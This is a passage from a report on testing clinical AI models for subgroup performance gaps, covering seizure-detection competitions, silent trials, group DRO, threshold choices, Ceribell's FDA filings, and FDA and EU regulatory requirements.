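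Basar and colleagues did not break the results down by view or patient group within each hospital. They also had only the product's yes-or-no answers, so they could not check whether another threshold would have worked better at the weaker sites. A hospital negotiating a test with a vendor should ask for the underlying scores.

### SzCORE, an external test of 28 seizure detectors

For EEG, the most informative external test is a competition that researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, ran with their SzCORE scoring rules. *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection* (Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues, 2026) reports that 19 teams submitted 30 finished programs, and the organizers were able to run 28 of them. Developers could train on any data but never saw the test recordings.

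The recordings came from 65 patients at one Danish epilepsy centre and totalled 4,360 hours. Three specialists independently marked the seizures, 398 in all, and settled disagreements by discussion. A detection counted as correct if any part of it fell between 30 seconds before a seizure's start and 60 seconds after its end. The main score was F1, and "precision" in the table means positive predictive value. Each measure is the average of the values for individual patients.

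| Algorithm | F1 | Sensitivity | Precision | False positives a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sz Transformer | 32% | 37% | 29% | 1.34 |
| DeepSOZ-HEM | 30% | 58% | 21% | 14 |
| S4Seizure v2 | 27% | 30% | 25% | 2 |
| HySEIZa v1 | 24% | 60% | 15% | 13 |
| S4Seizure v3 | 22% | 56% | 14% | 13 |
| STORM | 2% | 99% | 1% | 290 |

The two S4Seizure entries are the same model at different thresholds. No entry combined high sensitivity with few false alarms. Only one seizure was missed by all 28 algorithms, but some, like STORM, raised hundreds of false alarms a day.

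Sz Transformer had the best average F1, but HySEIZa v1 had the best average rank when the researchers ranked the algorithms separately for each patient. They explain that an algorithm that flags few events can score very well in some patients and zero in others. The two algorithms did not differ significantly, so it is unclear from the competition which is more dependable.

The variation between patients is clearer. In 15 of the 65 patients, the five algorithms with the highest F1 all scored zero, meaning they detected no seizures. Some of these patients may have had only one or two seizures, which makes a zero more likely. Seizures that fewer than a quarter of the algorithms detected were also shorter, with a median of 48 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for those that more than three quarters detected.

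Nearly all the developers had reported higher F1 scores from their own tests. The move to a new hospital is one possible reason. Another is that the developers had chosen their own data. EPFL's *SzCORE framework for validation of epileptic seizure detection algorithms* says that the choice of data, split and metric can radically change an algorithm's result. Software can also score higher than 32%. Dan and colleagues cite an F1 of 44.1% for Encevis, a commercial program, on a comparable dataset with slightly more lenient scoring.

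Only eight of the patients were children, the youngest was five, and the paper gives no separate results for them. Every patient had at least one seizure during a stay in an epilepsy ward. The scores are therefore little guide to performance in infants or in intensive care, where SPaRCNet had struggled with children on life support. Submissions closed on 16 February 2025, and although the platform still accepts entries, scores for later ones do not appear to have been published. It is therefore unclear how much newer detectors have improved on this test.

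### Silent use

Even external tests normally use stored data that somebody has selected and converted. In silent use, also called a silent trial or shadow mode, the model runs on live cases in the hospital where staff will use it, but the clinicians treating those patients do not see its output. *Accelerating health system innovation* describes how Duke University's health system does this last, after testing on stored data and, where possible, on more recent patients and at community hospitals.

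*DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside a hospital's record system, names two kinds of fault that silent use can reveal: a broken connection between the hospital's systems and the model, and a stored test set that depends on information not yet available when the model must give its answer. For instance, Basar and colleagues included only patients who also had a CT scan, often after the X-ray. In live use, the model would have to read every patient's X-ray.

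In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested their model at a Toronto children's hospital. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery for a blockage. From August to December 2020, a separate team recorded its predictions while the clinicians worked as usual.

| Test | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
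| Random fifth of the stored images | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Same trial, images reprocessed | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.52 |

The model had flagged every kidney in the first trial. The team suspected a change in the patients' ages, which averaged 35 weeks instead of the earlier 61, and in which kidney was affected. Giving the model this information raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the stored images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs restored most of the AUROC, but specificity was still far below 0.69, so the old threshold no longer suited the new images.

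The 2025 comparison of X-ray collections also found very high sensitivity with almost no specificity. An evaluator who sees this pattern should check the image processing before looking for a cause in the patient population.

Kwong and colleagues then checked subgroups in the second trial. Sensitivity was at least 95% for both sexes, each make of ultrasound machine, and every postal area that had a blocked kidney. But the 100% sensitivity for girls is based on six blocked kidneys, so its exact 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%. Kwong and colleagues report that specificity was above 50% in every subgroup, but their table gives 48% for patients with swelling on the left side.

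### How long a silent trial must run

To estimate how long a trial will take, divide the number of diseased cases required in the subgroup by the number the hospital sees each day. Suppose a hospital takes 100 emergency chest X-rays a day and 1.2% show a pneumothorax, as in the sample of 346 that *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes. Collecting 139 cases would take about four months. If half of the cases are small and the evaluator suspects a sensitivity of only 0.60 for them, the trial needs 369 small pneumothoraces, which would take about 20 months to collect.

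Even these estimates are rough, because that sample contained only four pneumothoraces. The true prevalence could be from about 0.3% to 2.9%, so collecting the first 139 cases could take anywhere from seven weeks to more than a year.

One hospital may never collect enough cases of a rarer condition. In Gupta and colleagues' test of a children's seizure program, 18 of 644 EEGs showed suspected status epilepticus. At that rate, a hospital that recorded ten children's EEGs a week would need more than nine years to reach 139 cases.

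A practical solution is to measure different things on live and stored cases. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial system silently at seven NHS trusts in Greater Manchester. In two months it read 13,802 X-rays that family doctors had requested. The researchers used these live X-rays to count how many patients would move up the reading queue, and measured sensitivity on stored X-rays from 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer. The trial was too short to establish how many of the live patients had lung cancer, so they assumed that 1% had a detectable case.

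| Findings that trigger priority | Share of live X-rays given priority | Sensitivity on stored cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 18 findings most strongly linked to cancer | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| 32 findings chosen with clinicians | 21.6% | 95.9% |
| All 41 high-priority findings | 37.9% | 97.3% |

The software's sensitivity for lung cancer in general is probably lower than these figures, because the stored cases included only cancers where the original report had described an abnormality. The co-authors included employees of the software's maker and of the company whose platform ran it. A hospital could test a rare subgroup the same way, by sending stored cases through the live system. This would test the connection and the image processing as well as the model.

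*Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (Adelaide University, 2026) summarises a review that found no clear guidelines for silent trials and wide variation in how researchers run them. Project CANAIRI, an international collaboration, is now writing guidelines, according to the trade magazine mivision. Until those are published, each hospital has to write its own protocol, with the subgroups and the minimum number of cases fixed in advance. The protocol should also specify who will contact the patient's doctor if the silent output reveals a pneumothorax that the radiologist missed.

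## Deciding whether the model may be used

Once an evaluator has confirmed a performance gap, the developer can change the model or narrow the group of patients it is for. A hospital that bought the finished model usually cannot retrain it, so it has to work around the gap or not use the model.

| Choice | Who can usually make it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model and test it again | Developer | Better training data and fresh test cases |
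| Adjust the threshold | Developer, or a hospital if the product allows it | Separate cases for choosing the threshold and for testing it |
| Refer the subgroup to a specialist | Hospital | A trait that staff know before they see the model's result |
| Exclude the subgroup from the indications | Developer or regulator | The same, plus a way to keep staff from using the output |
| Reject the model | Hospital or regulator | Usual care or another product that serves patients at least as well |

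A hospital can't refer or exclude every subgroup on which a model fails. It knows each patient's age, so it can send every child's EEG to a specialist. It can't do this for patients with small pneumothoraces, because nobody knows who has one until someone reads the X-ray. Staff can see whether a patient has a chest drain, but nearly all emergency patients arrive without one, so referring or excluding patients without drains would leave out almost everyone the software could help.

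### Retraining and fresh test cases

Retraining is the only choice that can make the model better at telling sick from healthy patients in the subgroup. It works best when it addresses the cause of the gap. Saab and colleagues closed most of the gap between adults and children by retraining their seizure detector on 26 labels instead of one. But if wrong labels cause the gap, more training images with the same labeling errors will do little to close it.

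Retraining a model can also create new gaps. In the comparison of adapters for chest X-ray foundation models, an adapter that reduced one gap often widened another, so the evaluator has to repeat the tests for every subgroup on the list, including those where the old model did well.

The test cases should be new too. Suppose a detector found 42 of 60 untreated pneumothoraces, and its developers train five new versions and test them on the same 60 images. If every version has a true sensitivity of 0.70 and they make their errors independently, the best of the five will score about 0.77 on average. In practice the versions would miss many of the same cases, which makes this effect smaller, but a developer who picks the best score will still tend to overstate the improvement.

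### Group DRO

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, where the loss for one image is high if the network gives a low probability to the correct answer. A rare subgroup has little influence on that average. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of the worst group instead. It looks for the network settings θ that achieve

min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

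where g is a group, n_g is the number of training images in it, and the sum adds the losses ℓ for those images xᵢ and their labels yᵢ. The invented table below shows how the two methods can prefer different versions of a pneumothorax detector.

| | Loss with a drain (80% of images) | Loss without a drain (20%) | Average loss | Worst group's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
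| Version 2 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

Ordinary training selects version 1 because its average loss is lower, while group DRO selects version 2, which does better on patients without a drain but worse on those with one.

The program gives each group a weight. After each batch of images, it multiplies each weight by exp(η × that group's loss), where η is a small step size, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. It then adjusts the network using the weighted losses. If both groups in version 1 started with a weight of 0.50 and η were 1, which is much larger than usual, the weights would become 0.33 and 0.67 after one step.

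Developers usually define the groups by label and cue together, so pneumothorax and drains give four groups. Labelling the training images by group takes much more work than labelling the test images, because training sets are much larger. Bissoto and colleagues avoided this labelling by using clusters as the groups when they retrained their classifier, but they had too few pacemaker images to show whether it helped.

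Sagawa, Koh and colleagues introduced the method for neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). On two photograph datasets and one text dataset, it raised accuracy in the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points while average accuracy stayed high. But it worked only when they also limited how closely the network could fit its training data. Without that limit, a large network can fit every training image almost perfectly, including those in the rare groups. The training losses then all fall close to zero, so the weights on those losses have little effect, and the failures appear only on new images.

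Results on chest X-rays are less impressive. Zhang and colleagues compared nine training methods, including group DRO, in the 2022 paper in which they checked the MIMIC-CXR labels. The methods meant to help the worst group did no better than balancing the groups in the training data. The methods meant to equalise performance between groups did so by making it worse for every group.

In 2024, Yang and colleagues had more success reducing the age gap in missed cardiomegaly. But the versions that best combined accuracy with small gaps at the original hospital lost that advantage on data from other hospitals. Developers should therefore try balanced training data first, and hospitals should not assume that a correction made elsewhere will work on their own patients.

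Retraining can shrink the gap between subgroups mostly by making the model worse for one of them, so a smaller gap alone is not evidence of success. Suppose sensitivity falls from 0.95 to 0.60 for patients with a drain and rises from 0.50 to 0.55 for those without. The gap shrinks from 45 percentage points to 5, but the model misses far more of the patients with a drain and only slightly fewer of those without. The developer should report each subgroup's results, including false alarms, before and after retraining.

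### One threshold or several

Lowering the threshold for one subgroup can reduce missed disease in that subgroup without retraining the model. This works well when the model ranks patients properly but scores the whole subgroup too low, as with group B in the earlier example, where it raised sensitivity from 0.50 to 0.84.

Giving a group its own threshold does not improve how well the model ranks that group's patients. Suppose that in a third group, C, the scores of healthy and diseased patients are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but their means are only 1 apart instead of 2. The AUROC is then 0.76. The hospital can still choose a threshold with a sensitivity of 0.84, but specificity falls to 0.50, so the model flags half of the healthy patients.

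The best argument against separate thresholds is that, when a model is calibrated in both groups, they treat patients with the same risk differently. If a score of 0.15 means a 15% chance of disease in both men and women, and the threshold is 0.10 for women and 0.20 for men, a woman with that score would get a CT scan but a man would not. A shared threshold treats them alike, but it may still produce different sensitivities, for example because the disease is less common in one group and its patients have lower scores.

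This argument fails when the scores are not calibrated in each subgroup. If a score of 0.15 means a 15% risk in men and a 30% risk in women, a shared threshold treats patients with equal risk differently. The evaluator should therefore check calibration in each subgroup before choosing separate thresholds. If the scores are calibrated, a threshold that produces too many misses in one subgroup may be too high for everyone.

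Separate subgroup thresholds also depend on small samples. Suppose a hospital has 30 diseased cases from a subgroup and sets the threshold so that the model finds 27 of them. The few lowest-scoring cases determine where that threshold falls, and the model's sensitivity on new patients from the subgroup could easily be anywhere from 73% to 96%. The hospital needs to test the threshold on cases it didn't use to set it.

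Whether different thresholds are acceptable also depends on the trait. Few people would object to different thresholds for AP and PA views or for two makes of X-ray machine, since these compensate for a technical difference. Different thresholds by race are much harder to justify, because hospital records often lack race, the categories are crude, and a patient may reasonably object to a different standard of diagnosis. In 2021, US kidney specialists recommended dropping a race adjustment from the standard estimate of kidney function, partly because it could delay care for Black patients.

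Lowering the threshold for everyone avoids these problems, but it adds false alarms in subgroups that had no gap. In Pham and colleagues' study of rare findings, lower shared thresholds raised the number of flags on VinDr-CXR about eightfold.

### Referral and exclusion

A hospital can send a subgroup's scans or EEGs to a specialist without waiting for the developer. This suits premature babies' EEGs or X-rays of people with a rare bone disease, which someone with the right training can read. The specialist should read them without seeing the model's output, because a wrong "normal" can mislead even experienced readers.

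Referring a subgroup's cases to specialists fails when specialists are scarce or the subgroup is large. If a hospital takes 100 X-rays a day and 40% are AP views, as in ChestX-ray14, specialists have to read 40 a day promptly. A specialist may also do no better than the model if the disease is hard to see. An evaluator can check this by having the specialist read the test cases.

Excluding a subgroup from the indications protects its patients from a model that nobody has shown to work for them. Developers can lift the exclusion later. Ceribell's first seizure detector was only for adults, but the company later collected recordings from children and infants and obtained clearances for those age groups.

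An exclusion can cover a care setting as well as an age group. The FDA cleared a separate Ceribell product, the Status Epilepticus Monitor, for adults at risk of seizures. It is not for use in epilepsy monitoring units, according to a summary by the consultancy Innolitics (2023). In a test on 350 people described in the same summary, the software detected all ten cases of status epilepticus, so the exact confidence interval for sensitivity has a lower bound of 69%.

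The main weakness of an exclusion is that staff may not know about it or may ignore it, and many hospitals run software automatically on every scan. The hospital should configure the product to withhold its output for excluded patients, based on the recorded age or view, and check how often those fields are wrong. Exclusion also leaves these patients without any help the software could have given, and they may be the people with the fewest specialists available.

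Some products reject images or recordings of poor quality, which excludes cases that the indications don't mention. Suppose a detector rejects 15 of 100 pneumothorax images and finds 77 of the other 85. Its sensitivity is 91% on the images it analysed, but only 77% on all 100. If the rejected images mostly show rotated or very ill patients, the average hides another failing subgroup. The FDA recommends reporting how many cases the software discards and recalculating the results as if it had got them all wrong.

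### Rejecting the model

A hospital should reject a model if it fails in a subgroup where errors are dangerous and none of the other options makes it safe. The decision depends on how the hospital would use the model. A sensitivity of 0.60 for untreated pneumothorax would be a strong reason not to let software issue "normal" reports by itself. The same model might still help sort the reading queue if radiologists read every image and unflagged images do not wait too long.

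The case against rejecting the model is that usual care also misses patients, and even a weak model may flag some whom doctors would overlook. Rejecting it could also lead the hospital to buy a product that has the same performance gap but was never tested for it. A fair comparison requires testing usual care and any alternative products on the same subgroup.

Suppose the hospital that wanted a pneumothorax detector to sort its queue required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to be at least 65% in patients without a drain. The detector found 42 of the 60 pneumothoraces in these patients (70%), with an interval from 57% to 80%, so it fails. The hospital cannot refer or exclude these patients, and a separate threshold for them would make little sense because they make up almost all its undiagnosed patients.

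The hospital lowers the threshold for everyone, and the detector finds 51 of the 60. Because the hospital chose the threshold using these cases, it collects another 60, which takes about seven weeks if the emergency department sees 1.2 a day. The detector finds 49 of them (82%), with an interval from 70% to 89%, and passes. Specificity has fallen from 0.95 to 0.88, so there are about 12 false flags a day instead of 5, and the detector misses 11 of the 30 small pneumothoraces in the new set. The hospital could reasonably accept the detector for queue sorting, with a limit on how long an unflagged emergency X-ray may wait, but not for autonomous reporting.

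### Acceptance limits in Ceribell's files

Two FDA files from 2025 show how a manufacturer and regulator apply acceptance limits to subgroups. Both concern software that marks possible seizures in an EEG and alerts staff when seizure burden, the share of a five-minute window spent in seizure, reaches 10% ("frequent"), 50% ("abundant") or 90% ("continuous"). Three neurologists reviewed the recordings without seeing the software's output, and an episode counted as a seizure if two of them agreed.

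Ceribell measured positive percent agreement, the share of the seizure episodes identified by the panel that the software also detected. This is sensitivity with the panel as the reference. At each level, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for agreement had to be at least 70%. The upper end of the interval for the false-positive rate had to be at most 0.446 an hour, or about 11 a day.

The FDA's April file (2025) covers 1,701 patients aged one and over. In the table, each figure in brackets is the end of the confidence interval that was compared with the limit. The last column shows results for "frequent" alerts, which had the highest false positive rates.

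| Age | Patients | Frequent | Abundant | Continuous | False positives an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 11 | 450 | 96% of 129 (88%) | 97% of 60 (88%) | 93% of 27 (76%) | 0.27 (0.30) |
| 12 to 17 | 392 | 87% of 77 (73%) | 95% of 22 (73%) | 100% of 10 (100%) | 0.21 (0.24) |
| 18 and over | 859 | 96% of 140 (91%) | 97% of 61 (88%) | 94% of 31 (78%) | 0.13 (0.14) |
| All | 1,701 | 94% of 346 (90%) | 97% of 143 (92%) | 94% of 68 (85%) | 0.18 (0.19) |

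Ceribell applied the limits to each age band as well as to the total. The file marks every result as a pass but does not state what would have happened if one band had failed. The youngest children had twice as many false positives per hour as adults, and the confidence intervals are far apart, so a children's ward should expect more false alarms than the overall rate suggests.

The software detected all ten "continuous" seizure episodes at ages 12 to 17, but the file's confidence interval, from 100% to 100%, overstates how certain that result is. Ceribell probably used a bootstrap, which gives this interval whenever the software detects every episode, however few there are, because every resampled set also has 100% agreement. The exact interval for 10 out of 10 starts at 69%, just under the limit. By the exact method, no age band with fewer than 11 episodes could pass, even if the software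 detected all of them.

The November file from the FDA (2025) covers a version for infants under one year old. It divides 713 patients by postmenstrual age (the length of the pregnancy plus the time since birth). A pregnancy normally lasts about 40 weeks, so the first age band contains babies born early.

| Postmenstrual age | Patients | Frequent | Abundant | Continuous | False positives an hour |
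|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 36 weeks | 155 | 88% of 76 (74%) | 92% of 25 (69%) | 75% of 8 (60%) | 0.36 (0.46) |
| 37 to 44 weeks | 321 | 91% of 171 (84%) | 91% of 66 (78%) | 100% of 13 (75%) | 0.15 (0.18) |
| Over 44 weeks | 237 | 98% of 54 (91%) | 91% of 23 (68%) | 92% of 13 (63%) | 0.22 (0.26) |
| All | 713 | 91% of 301 (86%) | 91% of 114 (83%) | 91% of 34 (75%) | 0.20 (0.23) |

The limits were the same, but this time the file records a pass only for "the overall dataset", and its table has no pass or fail column. There are 18 results for individual age bands, one for agreement and one for false positives at each of the three levels in each band. Five miss the limits, three in the youngest band and two in the oldest. The FDA cleared the software for all three bands.

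Most of these misses reflect a lack of evidence more than clearly poor performance. For example, the software detected 21 of 23 "abundant" episodes in the oldest band, which is a good result from too few episodes. The "continuous" result in the youngest band is even less certain, since the software detected 6 of 8 episodes and an exact interval would run from 35% to 97%. Ceribell used the exact method here only where agreement was 100%.

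The higher false positive rate in the youngest babies is a firmer finding. It was more than twice the rate at 37 to 44 weeks, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. A neonatal unit that treats many premature babies should plan for about nine false "frequent" alerts per day of recording, compared with about five in the whole test set.

Both files also mention subgroup analyses by hospital and recording length, and the infant file mentions one by sex. They describe the variation across these subgroups as acceptable, but do not define "acceptable" or give any figures. A hospital would have to ask Ceribell for the results.

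The company's earlier file for adults contains much less evidence. According to the copy published by Innolitics, Ceribell tested that version in 2019 on 60 people aged 22 to 88, half from the intensive care unit of one hospital and half from the epilepsy monitoring unit of another. The software had to meet the same limits as in 2025 and be non-inferior to Persyst 13, an existing seizure detector, within a margin of 10%. It passed, with agreement between 91% and 95%. The file lists the numbers of men and women but gives no separate results by sex or type of unit. By 2025, Ceribell was testing on many more patients and publishing results by age.

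Both 2025 clearances also include a predetermined change control plan, which lets Ceribell release retrained software without a new application if it meets the existing limits on independent data. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance on such plans. The plans make it easier to fix a subgroup gap by retraining, but the public summary of the infant software does not state whether each band has to meet the limits after an update. If only the total has to pass, an update could do worse in premature babies and still reach hospitals.

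### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's most detailed advice on subgroups, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft. The agency published it in January 2025 and marked it "Not for implementation". Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the final version is among the agency's top priorities for the 12 months from October 2026.

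In the draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to plan subgroup analyses before the test. These should generally cover sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, hospital, recording equipment, and other factors that could affect performance. A chest drain could count as one of these other factors, but the manufacturer would have to think of it. If demographic data are missing, the manufacturer should explain why and how it has controlled the risk.

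The draft does not set a minimum performance for subgroups. It recommends having enough patients to test a subgroup properly only when the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that subgroup. Otherwise, "reasonable numbers" are enough. This fits the infant file, in which some bands had too few seizures to meet the limits on their own. The FDA also warns that poor performance in a subgroup could make a device unsafe for those patients and may narrow the population it is intended for.

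Hospitals would benefit most from the advice on labelling. The FDA wants the label to describe performance in important subgroups, at each threshold if the device has several. A hospital could then see how lowering the threshold would probably affect each subgroup before running its own test.

Manufacturers have rarely published such information. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) examined the public files of 692 devices and found the reporting rates mentioned earlier for age (18.4%), race or ethnicity (3.6%) and socioeconomic factors (0.9%). A file counted towards these rates if it described the people tested, even if it gave no separate results for any group.

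The FDA may have seen analyses that are not in the public file, which is only a summary. The review covers devices authorised up to 2023, so it cannot show whether the 2025 draft has changed anything. Ceribell's two files from 2025 give results by age but not by race, so they would improve only the count for age.

### What EU law requires

In the EU, software that helps to diagnose patients is a medical device under Regulation (EU) 2017/745, which has applied since May 2021. The manufacturer must specify the intended patients, provide clinical evidence for use in those patients, and keep monitoring the device after it goes on sale. Diagnostic software normally also needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices. The regulation doesn't list subgroups as the FDA's draft does, so manufacturers and notified bodies largely decide how far to break down the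 results by subgroup.

The EU's AI Act adds more specific duties for high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that a notified body must assess. Providers must use training and test data that sufficiently represent the people the system is for, and check the data for biases that could affect health and safety. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe the system's performance for specific groups of people.

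These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force in July 2026, amended the Act. The law firm Cooley gives the new date as 2 August 2028. The date or the form of the duties could still change. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to make device law the main framework for AI in medical devices.

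Cooley reports that the amended Act allows developers to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias only where this is strictly necessary. EU law treats both ethnicity and health data as sensitive, so a developer who plans to compare racial groups should record why the comparison needs those data.

If a manufacturer has lawfully sold a model of device before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, provided the design does not change materially. A hospital that buys such a device in 2029 may therefore receive no subgroup results unless it asks for them in the contract.
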